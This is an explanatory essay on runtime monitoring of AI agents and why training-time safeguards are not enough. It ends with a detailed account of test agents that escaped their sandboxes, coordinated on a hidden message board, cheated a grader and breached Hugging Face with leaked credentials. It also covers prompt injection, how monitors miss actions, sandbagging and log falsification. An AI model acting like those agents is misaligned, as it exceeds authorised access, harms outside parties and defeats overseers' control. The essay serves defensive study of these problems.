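# Runtime monitoring of autonomous AI agents as a security measure, and why training-time safeguards are not enough

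## What AI agents do and what it means to monitor them

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, carries it out through software tools and reads the result. Agents write and test code, run commands on company servers, move data between systems and send messages, often with no one watching. Runtime monitoring means observing an agent from outside while it works, so that a program or a person can intervene when it goes beyond its instructions. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a study from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), says that developers cannot yet guarantee that agents will always behave as intended. In recent incidents, agents have behaved in unintended ways.

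### The agent loop

An agent consists of a model and the software around it. Developers call this software the harness, while *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, uses the word "scaffolding". The model only produces text, and the harness turns some of that text into action.

OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the cycle in Codex, the company's coding agent. The harness combines the user's request with other instructions and sends this input to the model. The model responds with either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a request for one action, such as running a command or opening a file. The harness runs the tool call, adds the result to the input and sends everything back to the model, which may change its plan based on the result. One request can lead to many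 such rounds. A run is everything the agent does on one task, from the first instruction to the last action.

A chatbot's answer has no effect until a person reads it. If it contains a destructive command, the damage starts only when someone runs the command. An agent has already run its commands by the time it sends its final message, and OpenAI points out that a coding agent's main output is often the code it has changed on the user's machine. NIST makes the same distinction, limiting its questions to systems that make lasting changes outside themselves and excluding ordinary chatbots.

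A harness can ask a person to approve each action. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally did this by default before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93% of the requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and over time stopped paying close attention to what they were approving. Anthropic has since handed the decision to an automated classifier by default on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

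A company might ask a coding agent to repair a failing deployment, the process that puts a new version of its software into service. The agent reads the error log and finds that a server refused access. It searches the configuration files for the cause and finds a credential, a secret key that proves identity to a computer system. The key belongs to another service, such as billing, and nobody gave the agent permission to use it. Using the key would still make the deployment succeed, and the agent could truthfully report that the deployment is running again. This is an ordinary case. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation lists probing for credentials and access tokens among the actions to block.

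### Safeguards from training

Developers try to prevent such behaviour before anyone uses the model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. Direct preference optimisation trains the model directly on the comparisons, without a second model. In Constitutional AI, the model criticises and revises its own answers using a list of written principles, and an AI makes many of the judgements that people would otherwise make. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows how the amount of training data varies, citing 161,000 comparisons in one well-known data set and about 13,000 demonstrations for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that followed instructions.

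All of these training-time safeguards work by changing the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes. The deployment agent may well have acquired a strong tendency to leave other services' keys alone, but this is only a tendency, and no separate part of the system checks it when the agent acts. Ng and colleagues conclude that safety should be a contract that the harness enforces while the agent runs. They write that in several well-known failures the model's training was "either irrelevant or counterproductive". That goes too far, since training affects how often an agent attempts something harmful. But they are right that an agent that can change a database needs some check that does not depend on the agent's own judgement.

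### What a monitor observes, when it judges and what it can do

A runtime monitor observes an agent from outside while it runs and can raise an alert or block an action. Many monitors receive the agent's tool calls, and some also receive the model's written reasoning about its next step. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the tool calls, but not the agent's prose or tool results, so that the agent cannot influence the classifier's decision with a persuasive justification.

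Other monitors work at the lower level of system calls, the requests that a running program makes to the operating system when it opens a file or contacts another machine. This is useful because, as Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Tether*, a single command that starts a script can perform file and network operations that are hard to predict from the command itself. The deployment agent's tool call might read "run the deployment script", while the script presents the billing key to a server. A monitor that checks only the tool call could miss that.

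The timing of a monitor's judgement matters as much as the evidence behind it. A blocking monitor must approve an action before it runs. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes one that OpenAI built for Codex. Codex works inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment with limited access to files and the network, and a separate agent approves or refuses any action that would reach outside it. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

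An agent can therefore often continue its run after a monitor refuses an action. If a blocking monitor rejects the call that presents the billing key, the deployment agent receives the rejection as it would any other result and can ask its user for the right credential. A monitor can also let an action run provisionally. Tether executes each command in a disposable copy of the file system, holds back the command's network requests, and applies the effects only if the rules permit everything Tether observed.

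A reviewing monitor examines actions during or after the run without delaying them. It can take more time over each case and consider more of the run, including what the agent did afterwards. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system of this type for the company's internal traffic. Probes of the model's internal activity come first, followed by model-based reviewers, investigating agents, and finally people who respond. The drawback of reviewing is that the harm may already have happened. This is tolerable for an edit to a source file, because version control keeps the old text, and Anthropic lets edits inside the project folder through without a classifier check for much the same reason. But a later review cannot recover a secret that has left the company.

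Permissions and sandboxes are not monitors in this sense. Ng and colleagues class them as structural mechanisms, which work regardless of what the model does, whereas a monitor has to detect a harmful action before it can stop it. If the company had followed the principle of least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task needs, the deployment agent could not have read the billing key, and there would have been no harmful action for a monitor to detect.

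Whether a monitor can recognize what an agent is doing also depends on the agent. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which an observer can tell, from actions, outputs and other available evidence, what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Because monitorability is a property of the observed system, it can change from one model to the next even if the monitor stays the same. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several features that support monitorability are weakening in AISI's pre-release tests of new models.

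### Three sources of harm

Suppose the deployment agent does use the billing key. The log shows one tool call, and quite different histories can lie behind it.

The agent may honestly mistake the key for one that belongs to its deployment, because the file that holds it has a misleading name. Anthropic describes such mistakes as misjudging how far an action's effects reach, as when an agent treats a shared resource as a test copy.

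An attacker may also be directing the agent. In a prompt injection, the attacker plants text in something the agent reads, such as a web page, an error report or a file, and the agent treats the text as an instruction. NIST calls this "agent hijacking" when it leads the agent to take harmful actions. The attacker does not need access to the company's systems, because the agent already has it.

In the remaining case nobody has misled the agent. It has read in the file who owns the key, and it uses the key anyway because doing so completes the task. Anthropic calls this overeager behaviour and finds it tricky to catch, because the action looks like reasonable problem-solving that goes beyond what the user authorised. It puts misaligned models, which pursue goals of their own, in a separate category. NIST likewise separates out the risk from models that pursue the wrong objective even though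 no attacker has tampered with them. Overeager and misaligned behaviour can be hard to tell apart from the outside, since in both the agent uses means that nobody allowed.

A blocking monitor should stop the call whatever the cause, because the key belongs to another service. But the cause affects what information the monitor needs. A monitor may find planted text by examining what the agent has read, though this exposes the monitor to the same text. When an agent oversteps its authority, there is no such text to find, so the monitor needs information about what the user permitted, which users seldom state explicitly. The cause also affects what the company does next. It might relabel its files after a mistake, but after an injection it has to find the planted text and check which other agents have read it.

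### What computer security contributes

The idea of placing a check between a program and what it can affect is more than fifty years old. A 1972 study for the US Air Force under James P. Anderson described the reference monitor, a component that allows or denies requests by programs and users to access files, devices and other resources. It must check every request, the programs and users it controls must not be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to verify that it works.

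Each condition is hard to meet for agents. *Kairos* (2026) proposes a monitor on the host machine that handles every outgoing and incoming event, because a monitor at the level of tool calls receives only the actions an agent declares. Protecting the monitor from tampering is harder than with ordinary programs, because many agents can run arbitrary commands on the machine where the monitor may run. *Agenra* (2026) therefore requires protection for both the monitor and the path tool calls take to the tools, and gives its monitor a small core with mathematical proofs of correctness.

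A language model acting as judge cannot meet the last condition. It has far too many parameters for anyone to verify, and Sistla and colleagues note that such judges are themselves open to prompt injection. Some designs use one anyway. *AgentBouncer* (2026) intercepts system calls as a reference monitor does, but when a request falls outside a prepared profile, a language model decides whether it is necessary and safe. The model can therefore judge cases that nobody wrote a rule for. A proved monitor cannot, because it enforces only the written policy. If the company's policy never mentions the billing key, a monitor that is working correctly will still let the deployment agent use it.

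Intrusion detection assumes that some attacks will get past a system's defenses. Anderson outlined it in 1980 as tools to help administrators review audit trails, the records of who logged in and which files they opened, and Dorothy Denning published a general model in 1986. These systems raise an alarm when they find the pattern of a known attack or a departure from normal activity. Reviewing monitors grew out of this work and have the same main problem. False alarms can outnumber real attacks so heavily that staff overlook the real ones. Agents probably make this worse. They already have valid access, and their normal work includes commands that nobody has run before, so unusual activity is a weak sign of harm.

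Runtime verification took its name from a 2001 workshop, and researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center did some of the early work. An engineer states a property in a formal language, for instance that a program must check whether a list has another item before requesting one. A tool then generates a monitor that follows the running program and reports violations. The monitor checks only the run it observes, not every possible run. *Bounded Loops* (2026) applies this trade-off to agents. The trade-off suits agents because no one can work through everything a language model might do.

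This tradition also introduced rules about the order of events, and monitors for agents need them. In an example from Sistla and colleagues, an agent uploads a harmless status report to an outside website, then copies a confidential inventory into the report file and uploads it again. The two upload commands are identical. A monitor that judges each command by itself must allow both or refuse both, but one that tracks where a file's contents came from can allow the first and refuse the second. Many questions about agents are hard to write as formulas, such as whether the user would have agreed to the use of the billing key. *Bounded Loops* relies on hand-written checks instead, so the monitor itself also needs to be measured.

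### Two kinds of error

Suppose an agent takes 100 harmless actions and 10 harmful ones, and its monitor flags 5 of the harmless actions and misses 2 of the harmful ones. The monitor's false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions it flags, which is 5%. Its false-negative rate is the share of harmful actions it misses, which is 20%. The share of alerts that are false is a separate measure. The monitor raises 13 alerts, 5 on harmless actions and 8 on harmful ones, so about 38% of its alerts are false.

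Improving one rate usually worsens the other, a trade-off that Anthropic reports for its own classifier. A stricter setting might catch 9 of the 10 harmful actions but flag 15 of the harmless ones. Errors also add up over a run, because the rates apply to single actions and a run may contain hundreds. At a false-positive rate of 5%, an agent that takes 200 harmless actions will be stopped unnecessarily ten times on average. A monitor that misses one harmful action in five will let through an average of 2 when the agent attempts 10, and 20 when it attempts 100.

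## Why training cannot guarantee how an agent behaves in use

The argument against relying on training alone applies even to a well-built model. Training leaves some chance that the model will choose a forbidden action, agents act often enough for a small chance to matter, and nothing in the model's weights will stop the action once it is chosen. Ng and colleagues make this argument most fully. They list five mismatches between training a model and deploying an agent, and argue that scaling the model cannot remove them. Their reasoning about imperfect objectives, limited training data and missing backups applies to any model trained in these ways. However, most of the experiments they cite used models from 2022 to 2025, and some of those results are a poor guide to current systems.

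### A score in place of what people want

Developers cannot write down everything people want from an agent, so they train it on a measurable substitute. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the substitute is a score from a second model, which learned from a limited number of human comparisons between answers and gets some cases wrong. Training reinforces whatever scores highly, including answers that score well only because of that model's mistakes.

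Ng and colleagues cite 2023 experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who used a larger model as a stand-in for human judgement. By that model's judgement, answers first improved and then got worse as training against a learned scorer continued, even though the scores kept rising. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes unreliable once people optimise for it. The same can happen when developers train an agent on completed tasks. If the scoring program checks only whether the deployment succeeded, an agent that borrowed the billing key still gets full marks.

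This is the best argued of the five mismatches, since a better scorer narrows the gap but nobody has one that agrees with people in every case. The contrast with written rules is weaker, because a written rule is also a substitute for what the organisation wants. Ng and colleagues say that a rule requiring human approval for shell commands avoids Goodhart's law because it is a formal rule and not a statistical estimate. They also say that people can observe violations of a rule and fix them within hours, whereas a model that exploits its scorer does so silently. But if a rule omits the billing key, there is no violation to observe. An approval rule also works only while people pay attention to what they approve, and Claude Code's users gradually stopped doing so. Still, an engineer can read a written rule and correct it the same day, without retraining the model.

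### A limited set of situations

Training covers a finite sample of situations, and agents in use encounter situations outside it. Their behaviour in those situations depends on how the model generalises, which nobody can yet predict reliably from its weights.

The reasoning is sound, but Ng and colleagues' evidence for it is mixed. They cite 38,961 attempts to provoke harmful answers, published by Ganguli and colleagues in 2022, and report that attackers' success did not fall as models grew. Success did stay flat for three of the four kinds of model, but they leave out that models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback became harder to attack as they grew, which is evidence in favour of training. Another of their examples, Microsoft's Tay chatbot, lasted less than a day in 2016, before any of these training methods was in use.

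Ng and colleagues also cite a proof that any behaviour in any trained model can be triggered by some prompt. The proof covers only behaviour that keeps some probability after training, and it does not show how hard it would be for an attacker to find that prompt. Still, it correctly describes a limit of training, which makes an action less likely but does not remove the agent's ability to take it.

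A list of permitted tools removes the agent's ability to use any other tool, even in situations nobody foresaw. But it does not control how the agent uses the tools it permits. The deployment agent needs the command line for its job, and it would use the same command line to present the billing key.

### Text that redirects a well-trained agent

Instructions and tool results reach the model in the same input, and the model has to judge which parts to follow. Developers train models to ignore instructions that turn up in a web page or an error log. This training only makes the model more likely to ignore them, and a prompt injection is an attempt to overcome that tendency. Ordinary mistakes occur when an agent happens to meet a situation it handles badly, whereas an attacker looks for such situations. A failure rate measured on typical inputs is therefore a poor guide to how often the agent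 will fail on inputs an attacker has chosen.

Training has made models considerably more resistant to prompt injection. *Overview*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for its Claude Mythos Preview model, reports that the success rate of prompt injections fell from roughly 20% to near zero. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that a later model, Claude Mythos 5, had the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Much of the evidence in Ng and colleagues concerns attacks on models such as GPT-4 and PaLM 2, so it no longer indicates how often attacks succeed against the best models.

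A benchmark covers only the attacks its builders collected or thought of. Attackers can keep trying after an agent is released, and a planted text that works against one agent may well work against every other agent running on the same model. If each planted text had a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, independently of the others, an attacker who planted 1,000 of them would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

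### Rules that only the organisation knows

An agent can also break a rule it had no way of knowing. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment*, describe a company whose research department is working on a secret project called Titan. The department's agent writes in an internal log that it has fixed a bug in the Titan module, which is proper. The marketing agent receives the log and, following its instruction to keep customers informed, drafts an email about the improvement. Only the research department's records show that the name must stay secret. Better general training would not help, because the marketing agent lacks a private fact about one company, and that fact may have changed recently.

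Wu and Gong prove a general version of this. Suppose two situations look identical to the marketing agent, but the project is secret in only one of them. Any check that uses only the agent's information must give the same answer in both, so it is wrong in one. The proof holds however good the model is, and it also applies to a runtime monitor that has only the agent's information. Avoiding the error requires a check with access to the missing facts, which moving the decision outside the agent does not provide by itself.

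In simulated company workflows, Wu and Gong found that eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google broke such rules at rates between 14% and 98%, which suggests that the choice of model matters a good deal even here. Violations were more common when data crossed from one department to another. Newer models have since overtaken those tested, which included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Wu and Gong had designed their own defence against the problem. The figures are therefore better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is in real companies.

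Putting a company's rules in the agent's instructions may be enough when the rules are few and stable, but it works less well when information passes through several agents. In another of Wu and Gong's examples, "Fixed critical bug in Project Titan authentication" becomes "Improved login security" after two rewordings. It is debatable whether the final phrase still discloses anything, but an agent that receives only that phrase cannot tell that it came from a secret project, even if its instructions list every secret project by name.

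### What an agent reports about its own work

Ng and colleagues argue that an agent's account of its work cannot count as proof that it did what it claims, because training shapes the account in the same way as it shapes the work. They want the harness to keep a complete record of the run and to accept a task as finished only on evidence that a program can check without trusting the agent, such as a fresh run of the tests.

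The experimental evidence that training cannot guarantee behaviour is striking but dated. In a 2024 experiment, researchers deliberately trained a model to write secure code in one situation and exploitable code in another, and later safety training did not remove the habit. This shows that safety training can miss a hidden behaviour, but not that ordinary training produces one. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that OpenAI's o1 admitted its deception in fewer than 20% of follow-up questions. METR, another testing organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 exploited the scoring in all 21 attempts at one task and in 30.4% of runs across the whole set of tasks. Neither model is close to the current best. The argument for monitoring does not depend on these results, however, because a company would not accept a contractor's word as the only record of the work, and the same reasoning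 applies to an agent.

Most of the evidence on unfounded claims comes from chatbots. ChatGPT, for example, invented six court decisions that a New York lawyer then cited. The figures on code are more relevant to agents. In one study, 7.8% of the AI-written fixes that had passed a benchmark's tests failed the developers' full set of tests. Rerunning tests takes little effort, yet Ng and colleagues found that only 2 of 12 public agent systems had a documented requirement to do so before accepting work as finished.

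This part is the weakest as an argument about security. A check on the result catches false claims of success, but it doesn't catch forbidden methods unless someone has made them part of the check. The deployment agent that used the billing key could supply good evidence of success, because the deployment really is running.

### One layer with nothing behind it

A model's training is a single safeguard. If an attack, a later round of training or an unfamiliar situation defeats it, nothing else can stop a harmful decision from taking effect. Ng and colleagues cite studies in which further training on about ten harmless examples weakened safety training by more than 30%, as well as attacks from 2023 that transferred between different companies' models. Current models may resist these better, but the same problem arises with any safeguard that sometimes fails and has no backup.

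Ng and colleagues misclassify one of their examples as a failure of the model's alignment. In that 2023 incident, Samsung engineers disclosed confidential source code by pasting it into ChatGPT, and the model took no harmful action that better training could have prevented. Their survey of 52 incidents is stronger evidence, since they judge that controls in the harness could have fully prevented 40 of them.

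They also say that because each layer operates independently, an attacker who defeats one still faces the others. That independence needs its own evidence, particularly when two layers both rely on language models. Developers have nonetheless accepted the need for more than one layer. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists model alignment alongside sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring.

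### Small chances over long runs

Suppose an agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of taking a forbidden action at each tool call. Most people would call that safe for a chatbot that answers one question. The chance of at least one forbidden action in n calls is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance per call. For a run of 1,000 calls, that is about 1%. A company that completes 10,000 such runs should expect about 100 that contain a forbidden action.

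| Chance per tool call | Run of 100 calls | Run of 1,000 calls | Run of 10,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

The formula assumes that every call has the same chance of being a forbidden action and that calls are independent, so one forbidden action doesn't change the chance of another. Real runs satisfy neither condition. An agent has much more opportunity to do harm when it has just been refused and found a working key than when it is reading a help file. Forbidden actions probably also cluster, because an agent that has used the key once is likely to use it again. Clustering leaves the average number of forbidden actions at 100 but concentrates them in fewer runs. If each affected run contained ten, about 10 runs would be affected.

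Failures can also do more harm when they are not independent. If many agents read the same planted text, they may all fail on the same afternoon, and a company that planned for one failed run a week would face dozens.

Published rates are not obviously lower than the one in the example. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports some kinds of misconduct in fewer than 0.01% of the model outputs Anthropic monitored. That is an upper limit of 1 in 10,000, ten times the rate in the example. The figure cannot be used directly in the formula, because it is per output rather than per tool call and the misconduct may have been minor. But it indicates that developers can now measure misconduct at rates where the amount a company encounters depends on the length of its runs.

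### What training achieves

Training is still an important safeguard. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model as the generally available Fable 5.2, but without some of its safeguards against misuse. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that, in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios. The earlier Mythos 5 did so in 39%, and Claude Opus 5.5, another recent Anthropic model, in 3.3%.

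In these scenarios, as in the deployment agent's, the agent can reach a means that nobody authorised it to use. The rates do not apply to ordinary work, where most tasks offer no such means. But the fall in the rate could greatly reduce the number of forbidden actions that get past a monitor. Across 100 such scenarios with at most one forbidden action in each, a monitor that misses one forbidden action in five would let through about 8 of Mythos 5's and fewer than 1 of Mythos 5.2's. This assumes that the monitor catches the same share of both models' attempts, which is doubtful if training mostly removes the obvious ones.

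Other results show similar improvements. *Overview* reports that destructive actions fell from 25% to 0.8% over two generations of Anthropic's models. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research trained o3 and o4-mini to reason about written rules against deception before acting. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure...* says deceptive behaviour fell from around 13% to 0.4%. Anthropic has since had Claude train models autonomously, and reports in *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* that Claude improved benchmark results for all ten categories of failure tested without reducing the models' capabilities.

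Runtime monitoring depends on training too. A language model that judges another agent's actions also learned to do so from imperfect scores and limited data. Monitoring depends just as much on how the agent being monitored was trained. In *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic asks Claude to put safety first when its aims conflict, which means above all not undermining appropriate human oversight. An agent with that disposition leaves its logs intact and accurately records what it is doing, so it is much easier to monitor than one that tries to hide its actions.

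For the worst cases, Anthropic seems to trust its monitoring less than its training. Its August 2026 *Risk Report* rates it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, undetected misalignment that runs through all their behaviour. If they did, the company rates it only "somewhat likely" that it could prevent a catastrophe. This is a challenge to the view that runtime monitoring is the real safeguard and training is optional.

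An agent that misbehaves less often can still pose a greater risk. *Section 4a*, another summary from the same site as *Overview*, quotes Anthropic describing Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model so far but also the one that probably poses the greatest alignment-related risk. The model misbehaves less often, but it can do more damage when it does. If misconduct becomes ten times rarer and each case does twenty times the damage, the expected harm doubles. In September 2026 Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

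### Why tests before release do not close the gap

A developer can test how often a trained agent still takes forbidden actions, but showing that the rate is very low requires many tests. If 10,000 independent tests produce no forbidden action, the developer can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 tests without a failure, and the result applies only to situations like the ones tested.

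*Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) explains why it is hard to test an agent under the conditions it will meet in use. Ordinary software tests assume that the same input gives the same result, but an agent can take different routes from the same starting point. Its failures often come from the way the model, its memory, its tools and its users interact, so testing each part separately misses them. Instructions such as "use tools safely" have no exact specification to test against. The services and data an agent relies on also change after release, and the agent itself may change as it accumulates memory and receives updates. Researchers have given this last problem little attention. Of the 262 papers the study maps, 105 deal mainly with behaviour and only 14 with whether results stay valid over time.

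Tests can also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outside testers have usually received only the finished model, shortly before its public release. By then its developer may have been using it internally for months. Apollo Research says such testing could not have caught a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because it arose much earlier in development.

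Models also often suspect that they are being tested. AISI reports that in the British government's tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Considering this does not necessarily change what a model does, but cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points to a more telling figure from Anthropic. Investigators examined the model's internal activity in automated audits and linked an awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema notes, Anthropic gives little indication of whether those choices made the model's behaviour look better or worse, or by how much. The 3.1% in the weakened sandbox is open to the same doubt, since Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other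 recent Claude models did.

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a study published by OpenAI, traced o3's habit of writing that it was probably in an alignment test to a stage of training that aimed only at capabilities. Over that stage, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote this rose from 2% to 20.6%, although none of the training tasks concerned alignment. Later alignment training had mixed effects on the wider habit of reasoning about graders and oversight. In a test of whether the model would falsify logs, such reasoning fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In a test that tempted the model to underperform deliberately, the reasoning rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misconduct rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

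Even with the good result, Schoen and Nitishinskaya cannot yet tell whether the model acquired better reasons for leaving the logs alone or stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader. This matters in use, where an agent that behaves well because it expects someone to check may behave worse if it believes nobody will.

A model that suspects it is being tested can behave worse than it does in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. The tests covered long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but a correct description of the test's purpose improved its performance and a wrong one worsened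 it. The gaps between tests and real use were largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. A test score can therefore overstate or understate how safely a model behaves in use, and a developer needs evidence from real use to find out which. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and deployment, and with audits that try to provoke failures.

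### What "insufficient" means

Training cannot rule an action out. How much that matters depends on the action and on how many chances the agent gets to take it. If an agent takes a forbidden action in 1 of every 100,000 calls, a company that runs it 10,000 times, with 1,000 calls per run, can expect about 100 forbidden actions. The company may reasonably rely on training alone if these are unwanted edits to source files, which are easy to undo. But if each one sends customers' records to a stranger, even one is too many, and the company needs a check that still works when the model has made the wrong choice.

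Runtime monitors also make errors, so they cannot guarantee how an agent behaves either. The limits of training do not justify moving money from it to monitors. An agent that tries to use the billing key in 39% of opportunities will overwhelm any monitor, and the people who answer its alerts, far sooner than one that does so in 3%.

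## Incidents in which agents exceeded their instructions, and how they were found

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents found other people's credentials and used them to complete a task, as the deployment agent does with the billing key, but on a large scale. Nobody had told them to do this, and OpenAI took more than a week to realise it had happened. The case is unusually well documented because OpenAI published a long technical report and let outside investigators examine the agents' behaviour. In this case and the others below, operators learned of the problem from ordinary security tools or from people, not from a monitor built to watch agents.

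### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each worked on its own task in a sandbox that OpenAI intended to keep off the internet. OpenAI had switched off several safeguards to measure the most the models could do. An internal research model that the company never planned to release did most of what followed, and GPT-5.6 Sol did a smaller part.

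In its technical report, OpenAI describes how the agents left messages for one another on a shared internal service, exploited previously unknown flaws in it and reached the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face, which hosts data sets as well as models, might hold solutions to their tasks. They used user credentials that had leaked onto the public internet, along with further flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to run code on 41 of the workers that process its data sets. They also took internal credentials and copied four private code repositories.

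*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports about 1,200 agents, all in separate sandboxes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face's forensic analysis found roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days.

The agents were trying to pass the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. The break-in did not improve the agents' scores. Most already had the right answer by cheating, but they wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had found it.

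No attacker had misled the agents, and many of them understood what they were doing. One wrote, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm", paused, and continued after another agent told it to go ahead. Others read the message board and refused to take part. The agents described their conduct in plain words as they acted, which is fairly good news for anyone trying to monitor such agents.

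### Warnings that did not stop the tests

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the break-in. The agents' message board began in May, during training runs in which some tasks depended on files the agents could not reach. By May 26 some agents had found a way onto the internet.

| Date | What staff or security tools noticed | What OpenAI did |
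|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders handling the July 5 incident still did not grasp the significance of the board |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged scanning inside the research network, and responders traced it to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of the shared service | OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed cyber tests on July 7 |
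| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual activity involving the service's accounts | OpenAI began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |

The June warning is the most instructive because the tool worked and the responders still let the test continue. They had correctly concluded that agents were exchanging messages through the shared service and using it to move around the network. But the agents' task in ExploitGym is to attack software, so an attack in progress probably looked like a normal part of the test.

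The July repairs fixed the flaw that responders had found but did not stop the agents from looking for others. The agents regained internet access early on July 8, about a day after the tests resumed.

Missing the early signs also affected the model itself. OpenAI later reviewed the records of a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that the agent had probed forbidden infrastructure more often as the run went on, and had sometimes earned a reward for it. A monitor on that run could have alerted the developers to the probing and shown them that their training was strengthening it.

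Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Dubach, who reviewed the company's published timeline, writes that the agents entered its production systems on July 11 and Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer worried about its own data.

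The alert on July 19 concerned OpenAI's own network. Investigators connected it to Hugging Face on July 20, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. That was nine days after the agents had entered Hugging Face's production systems. In the five and a half hours between the alert and the first attempts to stop the tests, agents also gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster.

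According to METR, two of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. OpenAI limited the investigation to events from July 7 to 13, which excluded the warnings of May and June. Most of what outsiders know about how staff handled those warnings therefore comes from OpenAI.

### What other safeguards might have caught

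OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning. They covered many of its most advanced training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these tests. The tests also lacked safeguards that OpenAI's customers get, including standing instructions to stay within bounds and the second agent, auto-review, that approves or refuses Codex's riskier actions.

OpenAI says its production safeguards would have detected the incident, a counterfactual claim that rests on experiments done afterward. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI applied auto-review to a set of recorded runs and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. The company also says its current reasoning monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI also ran ExploitGym with Codex's harness and instructions, and found that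 this could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task to less than 1% of its earlier level.

This result warrants caution because a recorded run does not show how an agent would react to a refusal. These agents rarely gave up and would probably have tried something else. OpenAI had also used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at finding this kind of behaviour in old records, and its current system may have benefited from the same lessons. The monitor's success in flagging most of the dangerous actions is also hard to judge without knowing how many harmless ones it would flag.

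OpenAI had to turn off one safeguard, its filters against dangerous hacking requests, to run ExploitGym. It notes that the filters would have classed the test's output as unsafe. Because the whole test consists of hacking, they would have flagged an agent that followed the rules as well as one that broke into Hugging Face.

The agents were so open about their plans that a monitor reading their reasoning would very likely have raised some alert, and on this one point the evidence favours OpenAI. It is much less certain that anyone would have stopped the tests, given what happened on June 27.

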